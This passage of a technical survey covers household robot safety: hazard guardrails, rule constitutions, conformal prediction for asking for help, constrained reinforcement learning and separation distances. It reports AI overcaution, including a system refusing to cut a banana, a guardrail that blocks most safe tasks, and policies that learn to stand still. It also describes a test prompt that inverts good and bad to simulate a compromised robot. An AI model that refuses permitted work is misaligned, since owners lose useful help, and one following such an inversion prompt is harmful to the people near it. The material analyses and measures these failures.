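For a precaution to help, the guardrail also has to identify the right hazard. Choi and colleagues gave planners the output of different guardrails at risky steps and measured how often the planners chose the same remedy as human annotators. The planners matched the annotators 90.4% of the time when the guardrail got both the kind of risk and the hazard right, 58.6% when it got only the hazard wrong, and 28.4% when it got both wrong. For example, if a guardrail labels a kettle on a wet sink as a slipping risk, the robot may mop the floor and leave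 the kettle where it is. In the simulated tasks, the larger EmbGuard described the hazard correctly only 23% of the time, and GPT-5.1 did so 36% of the time.

EmbGuard also misses some minor injuries. The 24 hazard patterns behind its training data don't include scalds from spilled drinks, and the researchers left out collisions because they expect the robot's movement system to prevent them. The models they tested tended to overlook crushing and pinching, which are less obvious in a photo than a flame or a knife. A team building a serving robot could use the same method to add scenes of the robot carrying an open mug of hot tea over someone's lap, doing the same with a toy on the floor, putting the hot mug on the counter instead, and carrying an empty mug over the lap.

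### Watching while the robot moves

A robot that checks for hazards only before each step will miss a child who runs into the kitchen during the step. *HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes HD-Guard, a monitor that analyses video while the robot moves. A small, fast model labels each frame green, yellow or red. While the label is green, it processes one frame a second. A yellow label raises the rate to five frames a second and triggers a larger model, which reasons about the last few moments. A red label stops the robot at once, even if the larger model hasn't finished.

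The researchers count a warning as fully on time only if it comes at least 0.2 seconds before the harm becomes unavoidable. A hand moving at half a metre per second covers half a metre between two green frames, so the monitor could easily miss that deadline for a bump. The monitor is better suited to hazards that develop over several seconds, such as a robot carrying a pan towards a curtain. An immediate stop is also the wrong response to some red frames, because it can spill whatever the robot is carrying.

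### Rules in plain language

Developers can also improve a robot's judgement by giving it a list of written rules, which Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) call a constitution in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. The developers put the list at the start of the prompt, and a vision-language model then checks whether an instruction would break any of the rules.

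The researchers, at Google DeepMind, generated most of their rules from images. They began with ordinary images from robots and head-mounted cameras in homes and offices. A model suggested a dangerous change, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator edited the picture accordingly. The model then wrote good and bad instructions for the new scene, along with rules against the bad ones. Another process looked for exceptions to each rule and amended the rule to account for them. For example, Asimov's First Law, which forbids a robot to injure a human being, would stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, so the amended version requires the robot to minimise harm.

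The table shows how often Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model, agreed with human judgements under different constitutions. In the last column, the prompt also included an instruction to treat good as bad and bad as good, which imitates a compromised robot.

| Constitution | Length in characters | Agreement, normal | Agreement, compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
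| Short appeal to what a good person would do, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

In normal use, even the best constitution adds only about five percentage points. Part of that gain may come from the question, because without a constitution the model had to judge whether an instruction was undesirable, which is vaguer. Long, specific rules help much more when something has corrupted the model's own judgement. A home robot that nobody is attacking gets most of the benefit from a few sentences, so it doesn't have to process a book-length rulebook before every action.

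Rules can also make a robot over-cautious. In a live demonstration, the system told someone not to cut a banana because one of its rules protected fragile items. One generated constitution includes the rule "I should communicate clearly and obtain consent before performing any actions", and a robot that took this literally would ask permission even for routine actions such as picking up a sock. Sermanet and colleagues conclude that a robot has to combine its constitution with common sense, but a robot with enough common sense to know when to ignore a rule may not need many rules for ordinary situations.

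Written rules are more useful for things that no model can infer from a picture, such as a family's decision to keep hot drinks out of the playroom. They are also easy to inspect and correct. The system cited the rule behind its banana refusal, so an engineer could find that rule and add an exception for food.

### Rules that run as code

*RoboSafe* (2025) describes a guardrail that writes its rules as short computer programs. Before each action, a vision-language model lists the visible objects and their properties, such as whether they are sharp. It retrieves the three most similar cases from a memory of past situations and writes true-or-false tests for the current one. A test might check whether the robot is holding a knife, a fork or a hammer. An ordinary program runs the tests, and if any detects a risk, the guardrail blocks the action.

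A second set of tests covers order and timing. One might require the robot to take the fork out of the microwave before turning it on, and another to turn off the stove within a set number of steps. If the robot is about to break such a rule, the guardrail adds the missing step to the plan and lets the task continue, so it doesn't have to stop the task for every risk.

The guardrail's developers tested it in a household simulator with three planning programs. The table compares its average results with those of two older guardrails: AgentSpec, which uses fixed rules written by people, and ThinkSafe, which has a model judge each action.

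| Guardrail | Dangerous instructions carried out | Safe tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 96% |
| AgentSpec | 66% | 91% |
| ThinkSafe | 8% | 24% |
| RoboSafe | 5% | 89% |

ThinkSafe prevents slightly less harm than RoboSafe, but it also prevents most of the useful work. AgentSpec interferes little because its rules rarely apply. RoboSafe interferes almost as little, reducing the completion rate on safe tasks by about seven percentage points. It was less successful on long tasks whose steps had to be done in a particular order, where it raised the share of safe plans from 10% to 37%. ThinkSafe reduced that share to 6%, apparently because blocking one harmless step could end the whole task.

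These results look far better than EmbGuard's, but the test was easier. Many of the dangerous instructions were blatant, such as pouring water on a laptop or breaking a mug in the sink, and these are easier to recognise than a mug of tea that will pass too close to somebody's elbow. The initial examples in RoboSafe's memory also came from the same collection as the test.

Code is more consistent than written rules, because a finished test always gives the same answer for the same inputs, whereas a language model may interpret a rule differently from one day to the next. But neither can protect against a hazard the robot hasn't perceived.

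### When to ask

Sometimes only a person has the information a robot needs. For example, an owner might tell a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to introduce KnowNo, a method for deciding when a robot should ask. KnowNo uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns a model's unreliable confidence scores into a set of options with a known error rate.

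The designers first choose an acceptable error rate, ε. The method then works as follows:

1. Collect n calibration scenes that are typical of the robot's work. In each one, the planner lists several options, including "an option not listed here", and divides a total score of 1 among them. A person marks the right option.
2. For each scene, subtract the right option's score from 1. The result is high when the planner gave the right option little credit.
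3. Sort these n results from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Call it q.
4. In a new scene, keep every option that scores at least 1 − q.
5. If exactly one option remains, carry it out. Otherwise, ask.

Suppose a team has nine calibration scenes, in which the right option scored 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10. Subtracting these from 1 gives 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90. For an error rate of 20%, q is the eighth value (10 × 0.8 = 8), which is 0.70, so the robot keeps every option that scores at least 0.30.

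The owner asks for tea, and there are two mugs on the counter. The planner gives a score of 0.48 to bringing the steaming mug, 0.32 to bringing the one from this morning, 0.15 to making fresh tea and 0.05 to something else. Two options score high enough, so the robot asks which mug the owner wants. On another day there is only one mug. Bringing it with a lid scores 0.75, bringing it without a lid scores 0.15, and no other option scores above 0.06. Only the first option scores high enough, so the robot fits the lid and brings the mug.

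If the team wants an error rate of 10%, the position is 9, q is 0.90, and the robot keeps every option that scores at least 0.10, so it also has to ask about the lid. For an error rate of 5%, the position would be 10, but there are only nine scenes, so the robot would have to keep every option and always ask. The team would need at least 19 scenes for 5% and 99 for 1%.

The guarantee follows from an argument about ranks. If the new scene comes from the same mix as the nine calibration scenes, its result is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined order. The robot wrongly drops the right option only if the new result comes ninth or tenth, which happens at most two times in ten. The guarantee holds even if the planner's scores are inaccurate, but a robot with a poor planner has to ask more often.

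### How often the robot asks

In Ren and colleagues' kitchen experiment, a mobile robot had to pick things up and put them away or throw them out. The target was for 85% of its plans to be correct. It reached 87% by asking for help in 67% of the tasks, compared with 62% when it never asked. It completed only 76% of the tasks, because the arm sometimes failed even when the plan was right. In another experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food in several steps. With a target of 75%, it asked for help in 92% of the trials.

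These experiments used a language model from 2023, and a planner that gives wrong options lower scores would ask for help less often. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, train the planner for accuracy as usual but add a penalty whenever a wrong option passes the cut-off along with the right one. In the example with the two mugs, the wrong one scored 0.32 and the cut-off was 0.30, so the penalty would be 0.02. Training would lower that score until the robot no longer had to ask. Wang and colleagues report that this led to fewer requests for help than ordinary training. *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025) replaces the fixed formula in step 2 with a small neural network that also uses the geometry and meaning of the scene.

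KnowNo assumes that the robot can carry out whatever option it chooses. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops this assumption. Its robot generates ten possible movements, predicts the result of each and describes it in words. A vision-language model then scores these descriptions, together with "none of the above". If only one movement passes the cut-off, the robot carries it out. If several options pass, it asks what the person wants. If only "none of the above" passes, it asks the person to steer the arm, and learns from the correction. When the task was to put a cup into one of two bins, people helped during about 6% of the robot's steps, compared with 10% when someone watched constantly and stepped in at will.

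Yuan and colleagues also found that when the model was asked to reason step by step, it classed almost everything as ambiguous, and the robot requested clarification in nearly every case. Having the model first list what the person might mean, and how likely each meaning was, worked better. For example, if someone wants a block in the hole on the side of their "dominant hand" and all ten movements lead to the right-hand hole, a naive model will treat that hole as correct, while a model that first lists the possible meanings will include the possibility that the person may be left-handed.

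### What the guarantee leaves out

Conformal prediction guarantees only that the right option will be in the set at a chosen rate, on average, in scenes like those used for calibration.

A robot can meet its target on average and still fail in nearly every scene of one kind. Suppose one scene in 20 includes a toddler. A robot that was wrong in all of these and right in all the others would have an error rate of 5%, well within a target of 10%. The guarantee also averages over all the calibration sets that a team might have collected. With nine scenes and a target of 80%, the true rate for a particular robot typically differs from the target by about 12 percentage points, compared with about 2 for the 400 scenes that Ren and colleagues used. They also tightened the cut-off so that they could be 99% sure of reaching the target with the set they had.

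A household can also change. If a team calibrates a robot in a couple's flat and their baby learns to crawl a year later, the new scenes no longer come from the same mix as the calibration scenes, and the guarantee no longer applies. Labelling 400 single-step scenes took Ren and colleagues about an hour and a half. A manufacturer can easily do that for each new product, but few parents will repeat it at each new stage of their child's development. The robot could at least ask more often when it detects something that was rare in calibration, such as a person under a metre tall.

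The error rate doesn't account for severity. Bringing the wrong mug and carrying an open mug of hot tea past a child each count as one error, so a maker can't tell from an error rate of 15% whether the robot will cause a few disappointments or a few burns.

The method also doesn't account for the cost of asking questions. A robot that handles 20 requests a day and asks about 67% of them interrupts its owner about 13 times. At the earlier rate of 18 cents for half a minute of one person's time, that costs about $2.40 a day. Frequent questions can also undermine the guarantee, which assumes that people answer correctly. Someone who has answered a dozen questions may well say yes to the next one without listening.

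### Weighting mistakes by harm

A team can factor severity back in using the costs from the tea example, where fitting a lid cost 12 cents. The lid prevented 94 cents of expected harm when the robot carried hot tea past an adult, and $9.80 when the adult had a toddler on their lap. Suppose the robot finds a mug and scores its tea 0.9 for cold and 0.1 for hot. With a cut-off of 0.30, only "cold" passes, so the robot carries the open mug without asking, whoever is on the sofa.

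If the scores are accurate, the tea is hot one time in ten, and leaving off the lid costs an average of 9.4 cents with an adult and 98 cents with a toddler. The robot should then leave the lid off when passing an adult but fit it if there is a toddler. The lid is worth fitting when the chance of the tea being hot is above 13% with an adult, or above 1.2% with a toddler.

This calculation needs accurate scores, which planners often fail to give. One solution is to calibrate separately for different levels of harm. A team could set an error rate of 1% for scenes with a child near something hot, sharp or heavy, and 20% for scenes where the worst outcome is bringing the wrong mug. If 5% of tasks were dangerous, and the robot asked in 90% of those and 10% of the rest, it would ask in 14% of all tasks. The team would need at least 99 calibration scenes of the dangerous kind. Because the method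 needs only the planner's scores, the team could use edited photos instead of staging scenes with real children, provided the photos look enough like what the robot will see.

Another method, conformal risk control, limits the average harm instead of the number of errors. The team adds up the expected harm from the robot's mistakes on n calibration scenes, adds the worst harm that a single mistake could cause, and divides by n + 1. It then chooses the highest cut-off that keeps the result within the chosen limit, because the robot asks fewer questions when the cut-off is higher.

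Suppose the budget is 5 cents per task and the worst mistake, carrying an open mug of hot tea past a toddler, costs $9.80. With 400 calibration scenes, the total allowed for mistakes is 401 × $0.05 = $20.05. Subtracting $9.80 leaves $10.25 for mistakes on the calibration scenes, which is enough for carrying an open mug past a toddler once or past an adult ten times. With fewer than 195 scenes, the team could not show that the robot met the budget even if it made no mistakes in calibration, so the robot would have to keep asking.

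## Training a robot to avoid risk

A well-chosen cut-off determines when the robot asks, but habits such as keeping a mug level or slowing down near an elbow come from training the policy. Most policies start by imitating recorded demonstrations. Developers then often improve the policy with reinforcement learning, in which the robot attempts a task many times, usually in simulation, and actions that earned a high reward become more likely.

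If the reward counts only finished tasks, a robot that shoves things aside scores as well as one that reaches around them. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checked 15 policies that each completed over 90% of a set of simulated tabletop tasks. Between 18% and 28% of their attempts broke at least one safety limit, for example by pressing too hard or moving an object unrelated to the task.

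### A fixed penalty for harm

The simplest remedy is to subtract a penalty from the robot's reward each time it causes harm. Suppose a robot can cross a kitchen in two ways. If it hurries, it finishes 95% of its tasks and bumps someone in 30% of them. If it goes carefully, it finishes 90% and bumps someone in 5%. A finished task earns 1 point and a bump subtracts w points.

| Penalty w | Hurrying | Going carefully | Standing still | What the robot learns |
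|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0 | To hurry |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0 | To go carefully |
| 20 | −5.05 | −0.10 | 0 | To stand still |

Any penalty in the wide range between 0.2 and 18 produces the careful robot, but choosing a penalty is harder in practice because the team doesn't know these percentages before training. A real robot can also move at any speed in between, so each value of w leads to a different number of bumps, which the team learns only when training ends. *CSPO* (2026), which proposes an alternative, describes the usual result of a badly tuned penalty as a policy that is either overly conservative or keeps breaking the limits.

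A team that has put a dollar value on both the task and the injury, as in the tea example, could in principle use those values to set the penalty. But training rewards are rarely in dollars, and they often include extra points for progress, such as getting closer to the mug, which change how much a bump matters by comparison.

### A budget for harm

Constrained training lets the team choose the amount of harm instead of the penalty. The robot maximises its average reward on the condition that its average harm per task, C, stays within a cost budget, d. The training program sets the penalty itself, using a multiplier λ (lambda) that it adjusts after each round of attempts:

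new λ = old λ + α(C − d), or zero if that would be negative

The step size α controls how fast λ changes. While harm exceeds the budget, λ rises. When harm is below the budget, λ falls and the robot can work faster again.

Suppose the budget is 0.10 bumps per task, α is 2, and λ starts at zero. The bump rates here are invented.

| Round | Bumps per task | Change in λ | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 × 0.40 = +0.80 | 0.80 |
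| 2 | 0.30 | 2 × 0.20 = +0.40 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 2 × 0.05 = +0.10 | 1.30 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 2 × −0.02 = −0.04 | 1.26 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0 | 1.26 |

A shortcut past the sofa might raise both the chance of finishing the task and the chance of a bump by five percentage points. The robot gains from the shortcut only while the penalty λ is below 1, so it starts to unlearn it after round 2. By round 5, training has settled on a penalty of 1.26, so nobody has to guess the value beforehand.

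The team still has to choose d. It could use an injury rate that customers would accept, but researchers usually set d to a fraction of the harm an unconstrained robot causes. Meeting that limit shows only that the robot causes less harm than the unconstrained one.

### SafeVLA

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, applied constrained training to a vision-language-action model, a policy that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. Their simulated robot had to find an object in an unfamiliar home, pick one up, or do both. The researchers counted five kinds of harm:

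- colliding or getting stuck in a tight corner
- hitting something the robot had seen earlier but could no longer see
- disturbing fragile items near the target
- knocking down something precarious, such as a knife on the edge of a table
- touching dangerous equipment, such as a stove that is on

Each violation counted as 1 point. The budget was 20% of the harm the same model caused when trained for success alone. For finding objects, that came to about 2.3 violations per task. The table compares SafeVLA with two other ways of training the same starting model. Each cell gives the success rate and the average number of violations per task.

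| Task | Success only | Fixed penalty | SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82%, 12.4 | 75%, 4.8 | 87%, 1.9 |
| Pick one up | 91%, 7.1 | 92%, 7.5 | 93%, 0.4 |
| Find it and pick it up | 61%, 43.4 | 45%, 18.2 | 64%, 8.1 |

Across the three tasks, violations fell by 84% compared with training for success alone, and success rose slightly. The fixed penalty did worse on both measures in every task, though this comparison used only one penalty setting. Zhang and colleagues separately tried several fixed penalties, and none that met the budget matched SafeVLA's success rate.

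The robot probably became both safer and more successful because most of these harms also hinder its task. A robot wedged in a corner, for example, is not behaving safely and won't find the object. Harm to people is different, since a robot can bruise someone's shin and still deliver the tea. A team that trains a robot to avoid bruising people should therefore expect to lose some speed or success. Even in these experiments, the robot seemed to succeed slightly less often with a budget of 10% than with one of 20%.

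SafeVLA also averaged only 2.2 violations on tasks designed to be impossible, compared with 71.7 for the model trained for success alone. It tended to search for a while and then stop, as a home robot should when it can't complete a task.

None of the five harms involves a person, however, and all of them are weighted equally, so a falling knife counts no more than a bump against a door frame. Training also added them into a single total, which collisions dominated. Corner violations fell from 7.79 per task to 0.54, but contact with dangerous equipment rose from 0.020 to 0.065. Over 200 tasks, that increase would be 13 violations instead of 4, which could be chance. Still, a single budget puts little pressure on the robot to prevent a rare harm when reducing a common one lowers the total far more. Giving each harm its own budget and multiplier would fix this.

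### Newer policies

*SafeDojo* (2026) avoids real collisions during training by using a video model that predicts what the robot's camera would see after each movement. The robot tries 16 courses of action in these predicted videos, while one network scores its progress and another estimates the chance of contact at each step. In simulated tasks with obstacles close to the target, the trained policy finished without touching an obstacle in 53% of attempts, compared with 45% for SafeVLA and 39% for a model trained only on safe demonstrations. With obstacles farther away, both it and SafeVLA did so in about 50% of attempts. On real robot arms, its rate was 70% across five tasks, in a modest number of trials.

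Its multiplier, λ, didn't fully remove the need to guess a penalty. In one task, the rate of safe successes was 58% when λ started at 0.2, 38% when it started at 0.1, and 26% when it started at 0.6. Training lasted only 20 to 100 updates, with a step size of 0.05. Even at twice the budget of 0.2, λ would rise by only 0.01 per update, so its starting value mattered almost as much as a fixed penalty would. A team with little training time should test several starting values.

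A single multiplier also applies everywhere, so a robot may become slower in an empty hallway because it bumped people in a crowded kitchen. Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, address this by training a second network to estimate whether the robot can still stay safe from its current position. Training rewards only progress on the task if it can, and only getting back to safety if it can't. In five simulated settings, the robot completed the task without breaking a safety rule 9 to 20 percentage points more often than with SafeVLA, and total harm was 21% to 74% lower. Using the second network as an ordinary penalty instead reduced safe success in one setting from 54% to 33%.

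A home robot needs this kind of selective caution, but these policies are still far from ready for home use. When an arm had to reach past a single obstacle, Tayal and Nambi's policy succeeded safely in only 45% of attempts.

Fan and colleagues tried a simpler method with a policy that already succeeded 99.5% of the time. They collected 607 pairs of successful attempts, each with one safe and one unsafe attempt from the same starting position, and trained the policy to prefer the safe one. The share of safe attempts rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, averaged over three training runs, and the success rate fell to 98.7%. The method works only for a robot that already does the task safely some of the time.

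All of these methods make harmful movements less likely but don't rule them out. *VLSA* (2025) points out that training doesn't put hard limits on what a policy can do while it runs, so a safety filter still has to enforce those limits as the robot moves.

### The average and the worst cases

Suppose that in 1,000 tasks a robot bumps people 50 times, with a penalty of 1 each time, and scalds someone once, with a penalty of 100. The total penalty is 150, or an average of 0.15 per task.

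Instead of the overall average, the team can use conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst outcomes. For the worst 1% of 1,000 tasks, the team averages the ten highest costs. These come from the scald and nine bumps, so the CVaR is 109 ÷ 10 = 10.9.

| | Average cost per task | Average of the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 0.15 | 10.9 |
| No bumps | 0.10 | 10.0 |
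| No scald | 0.05 | 1.0 |

Removing every bump cuts the average by a third but the CVaR by only 8%. Removing the scald cuts the CVaR by 91%.

With an average harm budget of 0.10 points per task, the robot could scald someone every 1,000 tasks and still meet the budget by never bumping anyone. With a limit of 5 points on the average harm in the worst 1% of tasks, it would have to reduce the harm from scalds. In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) describe a worse possibility, in which a policy meets an average budget by mixing rare catastrophes with frequent over-caution. For example, a robot that scalded someone in one task out of 100 and refused the other 99 would meet a budget of 1 point per task, despite being both dangerous and useless.

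A limit on average harm suits bumps, which are frequent and mild enough that their number is what matters. A limit on a tail measure such as CVaR suits scalds. A robot that can cause both should have both limits.

The size of the tail matters too. If the team used the worst 10% instead of the worst 1%, the tail would contain all 51 harmful tasks and 49 harmless ones. Removing the bumps would then cut the CVaR from 1.5 to 1.0, the same one-third drop as in the average. To focus on scalds, the team has to choose a tail smaller than the share of tasks in which anything goes wrong, here 5.1%.

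Rare harms are hard to measure, however. If a robot scalds someone once per 1,000 tasks on average, a team needs to run about 3,000 tasks for a 95% chance of observing a scald. Simulation helps, and so does training the robot more often on its most harmful moments. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) drew a quarter of each training batch for their own method from the most harmful 10% of recorded moments.

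Their results also show the limits of tail measures. They tested five standard methods on simulated tasks in which a robot moves among hazards, with a budget of 25 points per attempt. The worst 10% of attempts averaged between 110 and 455 points. On one task, one method averaged 19 points, within the budget, but its worst 10% of attempts averaged 139 and it achieved little. Stricter penalties, including some based on CVaR, made the robots nearly useless without bringing the worst attempts within the budget.

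On walking and running tasks with a speed limit, by contrast, several methods controlled the tail, and lowering the budget on the average also did so in single training runs. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that training can control the tail when a robot can often do a task both safely and well. This explanation is tentative because all their successes were in one type of task and all their failures in another. Still, a team can check whether its robot meets that condition before tightening a limit. If the robot's gripper can't hold a full mug level, training with a different risk measure won't help, and the team should fit a lid.

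General caution doesn't necessarily prevent the worst cases either. *Mini-Batch Risk-Averse Deep Q-Learning* (2026) compares three policies for a simulated underwater robot that incurs a larger penalty for moving when it carries a heavier load. In runs without crashes, the worst outcomes were most severe under a policy with a simple rule for caution. The policy trained to avoid risk made extra stops to unload, so it spent less time travelling fully loaded. Similarly, a home robot that simply moves more slowly while carrying a hot mug keeps it near people for longer.

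### How training produces a robot that does nothing

A budget of zero can stop the robot from working at all. *SB-TRPO* (2025) points out that with a budget of zero, λ can never fall, because harm can't be negative. The careful robot in the kitchen example bumps someone in 5% of tasks. With a step size of 2, λ would rise by 0.1 after every round and pass 18 after about 180 rounds. From then on, standing still scores better than working. The same happens if the robot never touches anyone but a faulty detector reports contact in 5% of tasks.

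Penalising harm before the robot has learned the task has a similar effect. Suppose an untrained robot finishes 5% of its tasks and bumps someone in 30%. With a reward of 1 for finishing and a penalty of 1 for a bump, which works well for a skilled robot, each attempt scores −0.25 on average. Standing still scores zero, so the robot learns to stand still and never gets the practice it needs.

SafeVLA and SafeDojo avoid most of this by starting with models that can already do some of the task. SafeVLA also started λ at 0.001, so the penalty was tiny at first. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) uses a progressively increasing penalty to keep training stable near the limit. Tail measures can make a robot especially timid early in training. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement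 Learning* (2025) counters this by judging uncertain actions optimistically while the robot collects experience.

According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy can also become too cautious to be useful because its network overestimates risk. If a robot stops doing its tasks, its team should compare predicted harm with actual harm before loosening the harm budget.

A robot can get little done and still be unsafe. In one box-pushing task, Tetteh and Fleming's own method achieved practically nothing. Its harm averaged 20 points, which was within the budget, but the worst tenth of its attempts averaged 204.

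### Penalties for side effects

No list of harms is complete, so some researchers have tried to penalise side effects in general. The crudest version penalises the robot for every change it makes to the world. A robot can't tidy a room without moving things, so under this penalty it learns to leave the room alone. Two methods from around 2018 to 2020 instead penalise actions that remove future options.

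In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability, a measure of how much harder the robot has made it to reach each possible state of the world. Suppose a mug can be on the table, on the counter or broken, and each state's score starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.9 for every step needed to reach it. With the mug on the table, the scores are 1 for the table and 0.9 each for the counter and broken.

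- If the robot moves the mug to the counter, the table's score drops from 1 to 0.9. The penalty is the total loss divided by the number of states, 0.1 ÷ 3 = 0.03.
- If the robot breaks the mug, the table and the counter both drop to zero. The penalty is (1 + 0.9) ÷ 3 = 0.63.

Breaking the mug costs 19 times as much as moving it, although nobody told the robot that mugs matter.

*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2020) proposes giving a robot a set of extra goals, which can even be random, and penalising any action that changes how well it could achieve them. Suppose the extra goals are serving tea and mopping, and the robot could achieve them with scores of 0.8 and 0.5. If smashing a mug lowers these scores to 0 and 0.4, the total change is 0.9. The method counts gains as well as losses, so it also penalises the robot for picking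 up a useful tool.

Both methods compare what the robot did with doing nothing, which can mean several things:

| "Doing nothing" means | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The world stays as it was at the start | The robot stops other people from changing things, for example by taking away food before someone eats it |
| The robot never acted at all | After saving a vase from falling, the robot may break it, because it would have broken anyway |
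| The robot pauses now, after everything it has done so far | A simple comparison can miss delayed effects, such as a pan left on a hot stove |

One way to train a robot to avoid side effects is to penalize it for how much its actions change things compared with a baseline. The baseline can be the starting state, what would have happened if the robot had never acted, or what would happen if it paused instead of taking its next action. Attainable utility preservation uses the pause. Krakovna and colleagues compared all three baselines and also preferred the pause, with a forecast of what would happen next to catch delayed effects. But pausing can be unsafe when a robot is holding a hot mug over someone's lap. None of the three baselines considers what the owner would do instead, which is the most useful comparison in a home.

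Neither method is much use against minor injuries. A bruise heals, so over a month it removes almost no options, however much it hurt, whereas making tea permanently uses up a tea bag. Attainable utility preservation would penalize a bruise only if one of its goals depended on the person being unhurt. The researchers tested both methods in small grid worlds, and SafeVLA, SafeDojo and ShieldVLA all train on specific harms instead. A design team should also train on specific harms and use side-effect penalties, if at all, to protect belongings it forgot to list.

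### Where the harm labels come from

Constrained training can reduce only harm that can be measured. Simulators are the easiest source of this data because they record every contact. SafeDojo's contact network learned from 1,500 simulated attempts for each group of tasks, half of them with collisions, so no real robot had to crash. But its labels show only whether contact happened, so brushing a sleeve and striking a face are labeled the same.

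Fan and colleagues' simulator, OopsieVerse, converts force, heat and spilled liquid into damage on a scale from 0 to 100. It tracks damage to objects, though, and their test scenes contain no people. *ROBOSHACKLES* (2026) focuses on human injury, using real robot footage to train models to reject malicious instructions and avoid harming people. But refusing an order to hit someone is a different skill from carrying tea past them gently. A team that wants to train against scalds and pinches will probably have to build its own scenes, with simulated people who move unpredictably and penalties for contact that depend on the part of the body.

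Near misses provide far more examples to learn from than injuries do. A robot might scald someone once in 1,000 tasks but carry a tilted mug close to someone 50 times. Tayal and Nambi label near misses automatically. A vision-language model scores each image for how close the nearest obstacle is, whether the robot is heading towards it and how much room is left. Tayal and Nambi then calibrate the scores using one label per attempt that records whether anything unsafe happened.

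Replacing these graded scores with yes-or-no collision labels gave mixed results. In the arm-reaching task, safe success fell from 45% to 25% and harm also fell, which suggests the robot became over-cautious. In the object-fetching task, safe success rose from 49% to 60%, but harm also rose. Near-miss labels can also make a robot over-cautious, because it has to come close to someone to hand over a cup. The labels should therefore depend on speed, tilt and what the robot is holding, as well as distance.

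People can also correct the robot directly. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017), Andrea Bajcsy and colleagues let people push a robot arm while it carried a cup. The robot treats the push as evidence about what the person wants. If a push reduces the cup's planned tilt from 20 degrees to 5, the robot gives more weight to keeping the cup level for the rest of the task. A push can be ambiguous, because lifting the arm may change both the cup's tilt and its distance from a laptop.

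Unlike collision labels, corrections can also reveal over-caution. An owner who takes a mug out of a slow robot's hand has in effect labelled the robot as too slow. A team that records only collisions and emergency stops will train its robot only to be more cautious.

### Learning how much risk people accept

Owners differ in how much risk they will accept for a faster robot, and their choices partly show how much. Suppose a careful mode adds 20 seconds to each trip and reduces harmless bumps from one in 50 trips to one in 200. An owner who switches it on gives up 20 seconds to avoid 0.015 bumps per trip, so avoiding one bump is worth at least 20 ÷ 0.015 = 1,333 seconds to them, or about 22 minutes. If the same owner refuses a mode that adds 60 seconds for the same benefit, avoiding a bump is worth less than 67 minutes to them. At the $21.80 an hour used for the tea, that is between about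 $8 and $24 per bump avoided.

This calculation assumes that the owner cares only about averages. Anirudha Majumdar and colleagues dropped that assumption in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models* (2017). They observed people in a driving game and looked among measures of risk, ranging from the average to the worst case, for the one that best explained their choices. A home robot could use the same approach to learn whether its owner minds many small bumps or mainly fears one bad accident.

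People judge rare events poorly. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (2020), Minae Kwon and colleagues modelled a robot's human partner using a theory from behavioural economics in which people misjudge probabilities and feel losses more than gains. An owner who has never been scalded may choose a robot's fast mode only because nothing has gone wrong yet. The maker should therefore use injury data to set the limit for scalds, though the robot can learn its owner's tolerance for bumps from everyday choices.

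Retraining a policy for every household would be impractical. Moghimi and Ávila Pires train an agent for a range of limits at once, so that someone can adjust the limit afterwards without more training. A maker could then offer a looser limit for owners who live alone and a stricter one for when they have visitors.

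## Moving near people without freezing

Training can't rule out every movement that brings a robot too close to someone, so motion control also has to limit how fast the robot moves and how near it gets to people. If those limits are too strict, the robot stops every time somebody walks by, and in a busy home or restaurant it may hardly move at all.

### The separation rule

Industrial robots that share a space with people but must not touch them follow a rule called speed and separation monitoring. The robot has to stay far enough away that it could stop completely before a person walking straight at it got there. The required distance is the sum of four parts:

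- the distance the person covers while the robot reacts and stops
- the distance the robot covers before it starts to brake
- the distance the robot covers while braking
- allowances for error, because the sensors may place the person or the robot wrongly, or miss a hand until it has already reached some way in

If the system doesn't measure how fast the person is moving, it has to assume a brisk walk of 1.6 metres per second, according to *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021). The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 moved the formula into a normative annex, as *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) describes, so a factory that claims to meet the standard has to apply it. The same physics applies to home robots, although the standard doesn't cover them.

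Suppose a home robot moves at 0.5 metres per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then slows evenly to a stop in 0.3 seconds.

- The person walks 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 metres.
- The robot travels 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 metres before braking.
- It travels 0.5 × 0.3 ÷ 2 = 0.075 metres while braking.

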